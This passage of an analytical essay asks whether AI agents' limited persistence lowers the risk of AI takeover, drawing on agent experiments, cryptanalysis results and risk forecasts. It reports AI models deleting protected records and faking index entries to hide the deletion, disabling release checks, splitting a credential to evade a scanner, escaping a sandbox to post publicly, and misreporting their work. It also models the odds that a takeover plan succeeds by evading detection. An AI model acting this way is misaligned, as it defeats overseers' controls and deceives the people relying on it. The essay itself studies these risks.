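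With Grok 4.5, the old harness produced 68,000 changes in two hours, with more than 70,000 conflicts between them. Planners that had no information about each other had built three separate packages for the same query language, and Cursor had to pause the run. The new harness had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Lin graded runs by single agents only informally, so the comparison shows that a well-coordinated team does better than a badly coordinated one, but not that a team does better than a single agent.

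Companies have started to use agents this way for commercial products. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI about ChatGPT's advertising product, which Codex agents built without any human-written code. The team relied on layers of tests, isolated environments and batch reviews of changes. Even so, Yang listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the failures. Yang described engineers as managers of agents, so people still supplied part of the system's diligence.

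### Research that took days

Some of the most impressive long efforts of 2026 were in fields where a failed attempt does little harm and a success is easy to verify. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that is meant to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, using $100,000 of computing. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography occasionally gave it advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The attack reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

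Several agents worked together on an attack on HAWK, and one of them dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible. A single agent might have stopped there, but another agent kept working on the idea and found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The check on their work was also strong, because the agents wrote a program that carries out the whole attack. According to the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the program runs within hours against a deliberately weakened version of HAWK.

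A mathematical proof can have an even better check. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system to work on a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, and the system later improved the result twice.

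Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons to believe the new proof: Lean certified it, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. He doesn't know how much of the achievement is due to PSI's harness and how much to the model, so the proof is evidence of diligence in the system but not necessarily in the model alone.

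Another of Anthropic's results was much harder to check. Mythos Preview improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a version weakened to 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. At first the model made no serious attempt, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, it redesigned its own harness to look for new ideas. It needed three more pushes over the next three days, as it drifted towards simple attacks and then towards switching to another cipher. None of the messages contained any cryptography, but a person had to notice that the model was settling for less ambitious work.

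The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because nobody could test it by just running it. These are successes that companies chose to announce, so we can't tell from them how often such efforts fail. All of them took days, whereas a takeover plan might take months.

### When a failure ends the effort

Neither a cipher nor a conjecture reacts to a failed attempt. People do, and a bank that notices an attempted theft may close the account and call the police. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and someone notices a failure with probability q and puts an end to the whole effort. If nobody notices, the system is back where it started. The overall chance of success S therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives

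S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

With p at 16% and q at 50%, this comes to about 28%, however many attempts the system is willing to make. If q is 10%, it is 66%. If every failure is noticed, it is 16%, the same as with no retries. The formula is the same as the one for a weak checker, with q in place of b, because a failure that someone notices ends the effort, as does a failure that the checker mistakes for success.

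A plan with several exposed stages fares worse. If each of ten stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 11% of the time without retries. If half of failures go unnoticed and the system can retry after each of those, the figure rises to 31%. If nobody ever noticed a failure, it would approach 100%.

Real opponents could be harder or easier to beat than this. People who notice a failed attempt may strengthen their defences even if they can't find whoever made it, which lowers p for the next attempt. But a system that fails against one company might try another that never hears about it. It can also do much of the work in private. An agent looking for flaws in its own copy of a program can fail thousands of times before it touches anybody else's computer, much as Mythos Preview could with HAWK, and expose itself only for the final attack. It can't privately practise winning over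 a particular official or keeping a stolen server for a year. For those steps, a system working in secret would have to judge for itself whether things were going well, without the outside tests that made most of these long projects work.

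## Whether less persistent AI would be safer

An AI system that gives up easily seems unlikely to take over the world. A takeover would probably take months of secret work, and an agent that stops after opening 11 of 80 files would not finish it. If it did try, it would probably be careless, and people might find out. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and people notice half of the failures. A system that kept trying until it succeeded or was caught would succeed about 2% of the time, and in the other 98% its developers would learn that they had built something dangerous.

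The value of such a warning is disputed. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to avoid gambles. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant objected that cautious systems might wait until they were strong enough to win, while bolder ones would try early, fail and give people much clearer evidence than any laboratory test. Thornley replied that a failed attempt would convince people only if it got quite far, and that an attempt that gets far is more likely to succeed. People could also dismiss a failed attempt as one company's mistake, or never hear about it.

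A lazy system can't offer both benefits at once. If it never tries to gain power, nobody learns that it would have liked to.

### A lazy system with a hard-working servant

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that laziness in an AI would protect people very little. They first distinguish disliking work from lacking ambition. When people say they have no large ambitions, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a reliable genie could talk them into wiping out malaria. Someone who dislikes work may still want big changes that take little effort, and a more capable system can change more with the same effort. This seems right, and it is close to Carlsmith's point about crossing the street for a billion-dollar cheque.

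One argument against relying on laziness to make AI safer is that a lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant would do so, and then never have to work again. A lazy but very capable AI system could likewise build a more energetic one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that the system might "cure" its own laziness if that took little enough effort.

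An AI system too lazy to seize power itself might still build a successor to do it. Let V be the most effort the system would spend on gaining power, D the effort of seizing it directly, and B the effort of building the successor. If V is less than D but more than B, the system won't act directly but will build the successor. For example, if D is 10,000 hours and B is 50, a system with a V of 100 hours builds the successor, while one with a V of 10 hours does nothing. Laziness therefore protects people only while B is greater than V, and B falls as AI systems get better at building other AI systems.

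Making AI agents more persistent can already take little work. Carlini kept agents working for two weeks with little more than an endless loop. In an incident at OpenAI, a model that needed a command-line tool started a second coding agent to reach it. It ran that agent with approval requests switched off, which wasn't necessary. But to take over, a more persistent successor would also have to be reliable, have access to computing power and pursue the right goal.

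The law professor Peter Salib bases an opposing argument on the last requirement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a capable system would have the same reason to fear a stronger AI as people do, since the stronger one might not share its goals. Ensuring that it did would mean solving the alignment problem, which could make B very large. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. Salib's argument is less reassuring about lazy systems than about careful ones, because a lazy system might skip the safety work and release a successor that serves neither its own purposes nor anyone else's.

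Current agents don't behave like the lazy person in the story. Greenblatt reported in an essay for Redwood Research that agents sometimes gave the reviewers they started instructions that made the reviews much less critical, passing on their own low standards instead of getting a stricter review. An agent that stops early out of habit, perhaps because training rewarded short runs, isn't necessarily looking for the easiest way to get everything done. The servant argument applies to a system that weighs its options and dislikes effort, so it is mainly a prediction about future systems.

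### Stopping at good enough

A more formal version of the argument concerns satisficing, which means seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one. Suppose a satisficer's target is an expected nine paperclips. It needs to do no more once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, while a maximiser would keep looking for ways to make more.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argued that satisficers are unstable. A maximiser will, on average, do at least as well as a satisficer working towards the same goal. So if a satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its target.

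One reader imagined a game show in which a satisficer could meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Contestants toss a coin. Those who lose get 8 paperclips, and those who win can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 knows it would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect an average of 9, so the satisficer rewrites itself as one.

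Other readers pointed out that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine paperclips without rewriting anything, though it would then be acting like a maximiser. The result also depends on what the agent treats as good enough. If it sees no value in having more than nine paperclips, it gains nothing from a maximiser that would give up a certain nine for a tiny chance of an astronomical number. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser with a limited goal, so the disagreement was partly about words. His argument shows that a satisficer might have no objection to becoming or building a maximiser, but not that every satisficer would do so.

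Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in 2021, argued that satisficers, agents that settle for any good enough outcome, tend to seek power even if they never change themselves. He considered an agent that picks at random from the outcomes it finds good enough. Surviving and gaining resources makes many more outcomes possible, so for most goals, most acceptable outcomes require some power. In Pac-Man, a player who presses buttons at random soon gets eaten, but one who picks a random way for the game to end and steers towards it will usually have to get through the first level. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, applies the reasoning to a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience.

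Turner's satisficer ignores effort when choosing among acceptable outcomes, however. If 10 acceptable outcomes are within easy reach and 90 require gathering resources first, it gathers resources 90% of the time. An agent that chose the acceptable outcome requiring the least work would never gather them. The result also requires the agent to carry out the plan it picks, and an agent that abandons long plans is more like the player pressing buttons at random. The result is a good reason not to rely on modest goals for safety, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of laziness.

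### Could training make laziness last?

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could train a system to be lazy in a lasting way. They predict that penalising a model for doing more than a task needed, or for persisting with problems that took too much effort, would produce "something like a surface patch", which would fail once developers pushed the model hard enough to cure cancer. In their view, planning that pushes towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that limits its own effort and never builds anything that tries harder. They call this a recurring lesson of past research, but they don't cite an experiment that tests it.

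Risk aversion provides a partial test, since it is also a trait that would hold a system back from seizing power. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI systems to value money roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. However rich the system gets, u never exceeds 1, so controlling the universe is worth hardly more to it than $1,000. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer worth about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, is then enough to make it cooperate. They argue that the preference would be stable when the system reflected on it. It would not restrain a system that was nearly certain of winning.

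Developers can realistically train only on small gambles, but risk aversion has to hold when the stakes are enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes and tested whether it stayed cautious at astronomically high ones. Thornley, one of the paper's authors, described the results in the LessWrong discussion as "good but far from perfect". Training can evidently produce caution that extends beyond the cases in the training data. But the model was small and the gambles were hypothetical, so the result is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would stay risk-averse while changing itself.

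### What happens when developers add persistence

The third part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is that companies won't want lazy systems, because users want their requests fulfilled and persistent agents are more profitable. One experiment provides evidence for this, and also for the view that persistence is dangerous. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three jobs that they could not complete without breaking a written rule:

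- Bring a store of records under its size limit, when deleting everything permitted still left too much and the remaining records were under a legal hold.
- Release a new version of some software, when the release manager had not issued the required approval.
- Send a partner a list of customers, some of whom the company's privacy policy did not allow it to share.

In each case the agent could stop, explain the problem and leave the protected material alone.

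The researchers first ran the agents in an ordinary harness. They then added an instruction to finish the job, and whenever the agent tried to stop short of the goal, the harness prompted it to keep going, up to six times. Four other conditions kept these prompts and added a scripted user at each checkpoint. The silent user gave no response, the assenting user told the agent to continue, the delegating user said "I trust you", and the questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. Each model made 48 attempts under each condition, and a program checked whether it had broken the rule. The table omits the assenting user.

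| Model | No added prompts | Persistence prompts, no user | With silent user | With delegating user | With questioning user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7-flash | 47.9% | 79.2% | 62.5% | 77.1% | 52.1% |
| gemma-4-31b | 33.3% | 72.9% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 54.2% | 37.5% | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 0% | 27.1% | 16.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| All four | 29.2% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 50.5% | 31.8% |

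The prompts doubled the overall rate of violations, from 29.2% to 58.3%, and raised it in every model. Some violations took ingenuity. One agent deleted records under legal hold, then added invented entries to the index so the records would still appear to exist. Others switched off the release check by editing a file, despite the file's instruction that only the release manager could change that setting.

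A questioning user brought the violation rate back almost to where it had been without the prompts. But much of the drop also occurred with a silent user, perhaps because the agent had to pause for approval before its first change in every condition with a user. The rate was 39.6% with a silent user and 31.8% with a questioning one, a difference that could be partly chance, and gpt-oss-20b did slightly better with the silent user. The difference between questioning and delegating users is clearer. In the three models with publicly available weights, violations were almost as common when the user expressed trust as when there was no user.

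The study covers only three jobs and one commercial model. Finishing any of the jobs required breaking a rule, so an agent that lacked the skill to finish would have appeared to follow the rules. On jobs that agents can complete within the rules, persistence need not cause any violations. But in the comparison without users, the researchers changed only the pressure to finish, so the result is good evidence that persistence is itself a risk. It also shows that these models' habit of stopping is weak, since a few automatic messages overrode it.

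The same prompts made agents more useful, raising the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on ten hard optimisation problems. A developer who saw only that result would have good reason to use them, and some developers already use similar ones. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI guide that recommends telling a model to keep going until it has fully resolved the user's query, and a research harness that includes the instruction "never stop, never ask for input".

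Companies are also building persistence into their products. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI risk and careers, argues that every AI company is trying to build agents that excel at long-term goals, because a system that can pursue an open-ended goal such as making money is worth much more than a chatbot. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent Codex would create its own follow-up tasks and keep working until someone put it "to sleep".

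### Harms that need no diligence

A careless agent can do serious damage in a single step. At OpenAI, a model noticed that all its commands were hanging and issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before doing anything. This incident involved no long plan, and the "Hot Mess" paper predicts more accidents of this kind.

False reports can be more dangerous than visible failures because people act on them. Suppose that 4 of the 80 files in Russell's story had contained a serious security flaw, and that the agent had chosen its 11 files at random. It would have missed all four flawed files 55% of the time, and the user would have believed that someone had checked every file.

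The same failure in AI safety research could make a later catastrophe more likely. Greenblatt expects sloppy work to hold back safety research more than research on making AI more capable, especially once companies have fixed the faults that cost them money. Much safety work is hard to check, and he expects that people will soon have to hand nearly all of it to AI systems. He also argues that a sloppy model must be more capable than a careful one to be as useful, and that the extra capability adds risk. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a system that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce the risk from later models. It suggests satisfying that drive, which would take little, so that the system might concentrate on the real work. If nobody notices the problem, a company could rely on inadequate safety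 research when it releases a much more diligent successor.

Some sceptics of AI takeover expect most AI deception to be of this lazy kind. People lie to get out of work far more often than they lie to seize power. Training and the cost of computing both favour systems that get results with little effort, and imitating good work convincingly often takes less effort than doing it. A system shaped this way would flatter its users and exaggerate its achievements, but it would not attempt world conquest, because the risk and effort would be too great. A terrorist who asked it for a biological weapon might get something useless and be told it would work. These sceptics still worry that if such systems ran government departments, every statistic might improve while services got worse.

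Some agents claim to have finished work they skipped, but other cases of deception involve extra effort. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rebuilt it while the program was running. Both can help an agent appear to succeed. An agent can skip the work if a fake result will pass, but it may work very hard to get a real result by forbidden means if nothing else will do. A tendency to skip work is therefore poor protection against misuse such as computer break-ins, where a quick test shows whether the attack worked.

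### How long the shortfall will last

OpenAI's account is also the best evidence of how training for long tasks affects persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. A newer model, designed to work by itself for very long periods, often kept trying. In one test, it had to find faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the project's own instructions asked for a submission to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results to the website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The weakness may have been there all along, and they may have missed it only because they stopped trying.

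OpenAI paused access to the model and, rather than trying to make it less persistent again, trained it to remember its instructions over long runs and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no further serious attempts to get round the safeguards. But that same month, agents in a separate OpenAI test, ExploitGym, attacked Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues point out that the test included problems that no model had solved and that may have had no solution, much like the impossible jobs in their own study.

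The shortfall in persistence will probably not last long, at least for work that takes hours or days. Dang and colleagues found that training on longer examples reduces it. Better harnesses and a few lines of text also reduce it, and companies have strong reasons to use all three methods. Persistence is less certain to extend to plans lasting months, because training has so far used tasks of about a week at most, which mainly reward quick results.

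Honest completion is likely to improve more slowly than persistence, as Greenblatt also expects, especially in work that experts struggle to judge. For some time, people may therefore use agents that no longer give up but still misreport what they have done. People would then lose some of the protection that laziness provides, while false reports and careless research would still cause harm.

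## How much risk estimates change if the premise holds only in part

If AI systems are only partly diligent, a catastrophe could be less likely, come later or take a different form. The power-seeking argument can be used to quantify the effect, because Carlsmith gave a probability for each of its six premises, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first column of figures below contains his 2021 estimates. The reductions in the other two are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much partial diligence lowers any of these probabilities.

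| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Two premises halved | One premise cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six together | 5.1% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

The premises about power-seeking and disempowerment depend most on systems continuing to work towards a distant aim. Halving the probability of each divides the total risk estimate by four. A smaller cut makes sense for someone who expects developers to fix most of the shortfall in diligence before AI systems are powerful enough to matter.

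In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which the same cuts would reduce to more than 2.5% or more than 8%. These cuts are small compared with his own uncertainty. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

He had also made some allowance for the problem already. One reason he put power-seeking at only 65% was that the systems' "time-horizons and capabilities" might be limited. He probably used "time-horizons" to mean how far ahead a system's objectives reach, which differs from what METR measures. But the two overlap enough that halving the 65% partly counts the same weakness twice.

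### Why multiplication can mislead

Halving the probabilities of two premises probably counts a single obstacle, the lack of diligence, twice. Suppose developers have an even chance of making AI systems fully diligent by 2070, and systems without diligence never seek power on a large scale. The chance of large-scale power-seeking then falls by half. But any systems that do seek power on that scale must be diligent, so the chance that their power-seeking ends in disempowerment is still 40%. The total risk is 2.6%, twice the figure in the table.

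The estimate also depends on the number of premises, as Carlsmith warns. His appendix restates the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Only the last premise, that deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale, depends heavily on diligence. Halving its probability lowers the total to 2.3%. So someone who thinks poor diligence halves the probability of each relevant premise gets 1.3% or 2.3%, depending on how the argument is divided.

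A shortfall in diligence can also raise some of the probabilities. If agents that misreport their work make safety research worse, alignment becomes harder. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 50% would cancel a one-fifth cut in the probability of disempowerment and return the total to 5.1%. Canceling a halving would require a rise to 80%. However, carelessness could also lower the risk, because Carlsmith expects smaller failures to alert people before the worst ones, and careless systems would probably provide more of these warnings.

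*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the framing of Carlsmith's report pushes risk estimates down from the start. The report asks how likely the world is to avoid catastrophe, when in Eli's view the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this with Nate Soares's complaint that it may be more natural to think of the risk as a set of alternatives, any one of which would be enough to cause catastrophe. If three independent routes each carried a 5% risk, the total would be 14.3%, and halving the risk from one route would lower the total only to 12.0%. Carlsmith accepts part of this criticism and calls estimates built on his six premises lower bounds, because power-seeking systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false.

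Another flaw of estimates with an end date is that they count a catastrophe after that date as safety. This hardly matters for an estimate that runs to 2070. If the chance that powerful systems are possible were rising by one percentage point a year towards the end of the period, a two-year delay would lower the total from 5.1% to 5.0%. But the same delay could bring a forecast for next year close to zero, even though it would only postpone the danger.

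### The shortfall as a delay

If agents' time horizons in real work are shorter than in tests by a factor R, and both double every d months, real work lags behind by

d × log₂(R)

When task length doubles quickly, even a large gap in it amounts to a short delay. At the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November tests, the 33-fold gap that Naam found for OpenAI is a lag of about 18 months, and the 111-fold gap between OpenAI's internal figure and *AI 2027* is a lag of about 24 months. If two-thirds of the 33-fold gap disappears because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, the 18-month lag falls to about 12 months.

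The lag grows if progress is slower in real work, as Naam argues it is. The next table starts from an 80% time horizon of 12 minutes in real work and 6.6 hours in tests, and assumes steady doublings. The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original paper, and the twelve-month one is only illustrative.

| | Time to reach a working month | Lag behind tests | Time to reach a working year | Lag behind tests |
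|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.4 years | | 2.5 years | |
| Real work, every 3.6 months | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 4.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Real work, every 7 months | 5.7 years | 4.3 years | 7.8 years | 5.3 years |
| Real work, every 12 months | 9.7 years | 8.3 years | 13.3 years | 10.8 years |

The rate therefore matters much more than today's gap, and OpenAI's figures on it are mixed. Past forecasts are a reason to doubt the slowest rate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

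Progress has similarly fallen behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the scenario's rapid takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. In July they revised the pace to about 75%. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would then run from roughly late summer 2027 to the end of 2028, a delay of about a year at most.

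Delay lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to prepare. If each extra year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, an 18-month delay lowers the risk from 5.1% to 4.4%, and a delay of 4.3 years lowers it to 3.3%. Without better preparation, the risk could even rise, because companies would keep adding computing power during the delay, and the first fully diligent systems would be more numerous and more capable.

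### Five paths to catastrophe

Partial diligence affects some paths so much more than others that a single discount can't cover them all. The multipliers here are also illustrative, and express risk under partial diligence relative to risk under full diligence.

| Path | Effect of partial diligence | Illustrative multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| A long secret plan | Lowers the risk while it lasts | 0.25 |
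| Automated AI research | Mostly delays the risk | 0.85 |
| Long misuse campaigns | Lowers the risk slightly | 0.9 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Leaves the risk about the same, perhaps later | 1 |
| Accidents | Raises the risk | 1.5 |

**A long secret plan** suffers most from partial diligence because every stage has to succeed. With ten stages and no retries, the plan has an 11% chance of success if each stage succeeds 80% of the time, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Halving the failure rate twice makes the plan more than five times as likely to succeed, so protection that looks strong today could disappear within a few generations of models. A plan that is mostly waiting needs less work, as in a case Carlsmith describes where a system acts only after other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation.

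Automation can speed up AI research considerably while people still direct it. By Amdahl's law, agents that did 55% of the research ten times faster than people would roughly double its overall speed. The agents' lack of sustained diligence would mainly delay fully automated research. It may also make fully automated research more dangerous when it arrives, if the same agents have been doing careless safety research in the meantime.

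In **long misuse campaigns**, people can supply the persistence that agents lack. Unlike in a takeover attempt, most failures also do little to set back the campaign. Suppose a criminal group uses agents to attack 1,000 companies, and each attack has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success. About 107 attacks succeed, and the failures don't undo them. Poor reliability better protects a single well-guarded target, because attackers can't make up for a failure there by moving on to another. It also hampers unskilled attackers, who may believe an agent's false report that it has done the job. Carlsmith's 5% estimate doesn't include misuse.

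Gradual loss of human influence depends more on firms' choices than on any AI system's persistence, so agents that stop early hardly change the risk. Unreliable agents may delay the handover of important work. But after the handover, false reports make it harder for managers to see what they have lost, so the two effects roughly cancel.

Accidents become more likely when agents lose track of instructions or report checks they never made, but very few accidents could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Carlsmith set his threshold for high-impact power-seeking at $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and still thought it far from certain that failures on that scale would end in disempowerment. Accidents make up a larger share of the risk if serious disasters are counted as well as existential ones.

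If someone thinks each path would carry a 1% risk under full diligence, or about 5% in total, these multipliers lower the total only to 4.5%. If they instead put 4% on a secret plan and divide the remaining 1% equally among the other paths, the total falls to 2.1%. People who agree about how diligent agents are can therefore still disagree about whether it matters, because they assign the risk to different paths.

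### What METR's figures from Anthropic assume

The forecasts made in November 2026 rely on diligence in different ways, and several start from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data about released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

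The speed-up estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR doesn't accept payment for its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the reasoning.

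METR's finding assumes almost nothing about diligence. It describes what people and agents achieved together, so it already includes any time they lost to quitting and false reports. Ryan Greenblatt, who had complained that agents oversell unfinished work, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). If METR is right, agents have been more useful to AI research than Greenblatt expected, even with these faults.

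METR also concluded that no obvious bottleneck would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This conclusion depends more on diligence, because as agents take over the easier work, more of the remaining work is long or hard to judge, whereas much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

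### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

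A company could hardly dismiss all its researchers unless its AI systems could run long projects reliably and report the results honestly, so the milestone includes the full premise. The group used to quantify part of that premise. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone makes his forecast date about six months earlier. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described it as unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to automated coding.

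Most of the November methods extend other trends, such as the speed-up that employees report and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. Extending these trends avoids having to decide how long a task an agent must be able to finish, but it assumes that agents will gain the skills they still lack at the same pace as they gained the ones they have. The various methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

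Applying the April requirement to Naam's figures gives a much later date. Going from 12 minutes of real work to a working year takes 13.3 doublings, or 4.4 years at four months each. Starting from the matching test figure of 6.6 hours, it takes about 2.7 years. Even that is later than 2027, although automated coding is supposed to come before automated research. For research to be automated by 2027, either the doublings must come much faster or agents must be able to replace researchers without being 80% reliable on year-long tasks. Both are possible, but the second would mean companies need much less diligence from an individual agent than the group assumed in April.

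### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) also quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

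In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. If a takeover could happen that soon only through superintelligence, the last two figures would imply a more than 30% chance that people lose control once it exists.

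Current agents' lack of diligence barely affects that second probability. Christiano is describing systems much better than humans at almost everything, and such systems would have little trouble with long projects. Today's shortfall mainly affects how soon they arrive. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50% if companies take no proactive steps. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first year and then steady at the rate that brings the three-year total to 50%. An unexpected 18-month delay would lower the three-year figure to about 22%, but the risk over four and a half years would still be 50%. Christiano has presumably allowed for some delay already, so adding a full 18 months to his timetable would count part of the delay twice.

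His hope for a solution also depends on diligence. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find one that does during the rapid progress towards superintelligence. Those systems would have to do long, careful research and report failures truthfully, and current agents are least trustworthy on this kind of work. If systems become capable of a takeover before they become honest about their safety research, partial diligence makes the outlook in his scenario worse.

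### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that how fast society changes will depend on people and organisations. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. An agent that never tired or cut corners would still have to wait for the results. Most of their argument therefore holds even if the diligence premise is completely true.

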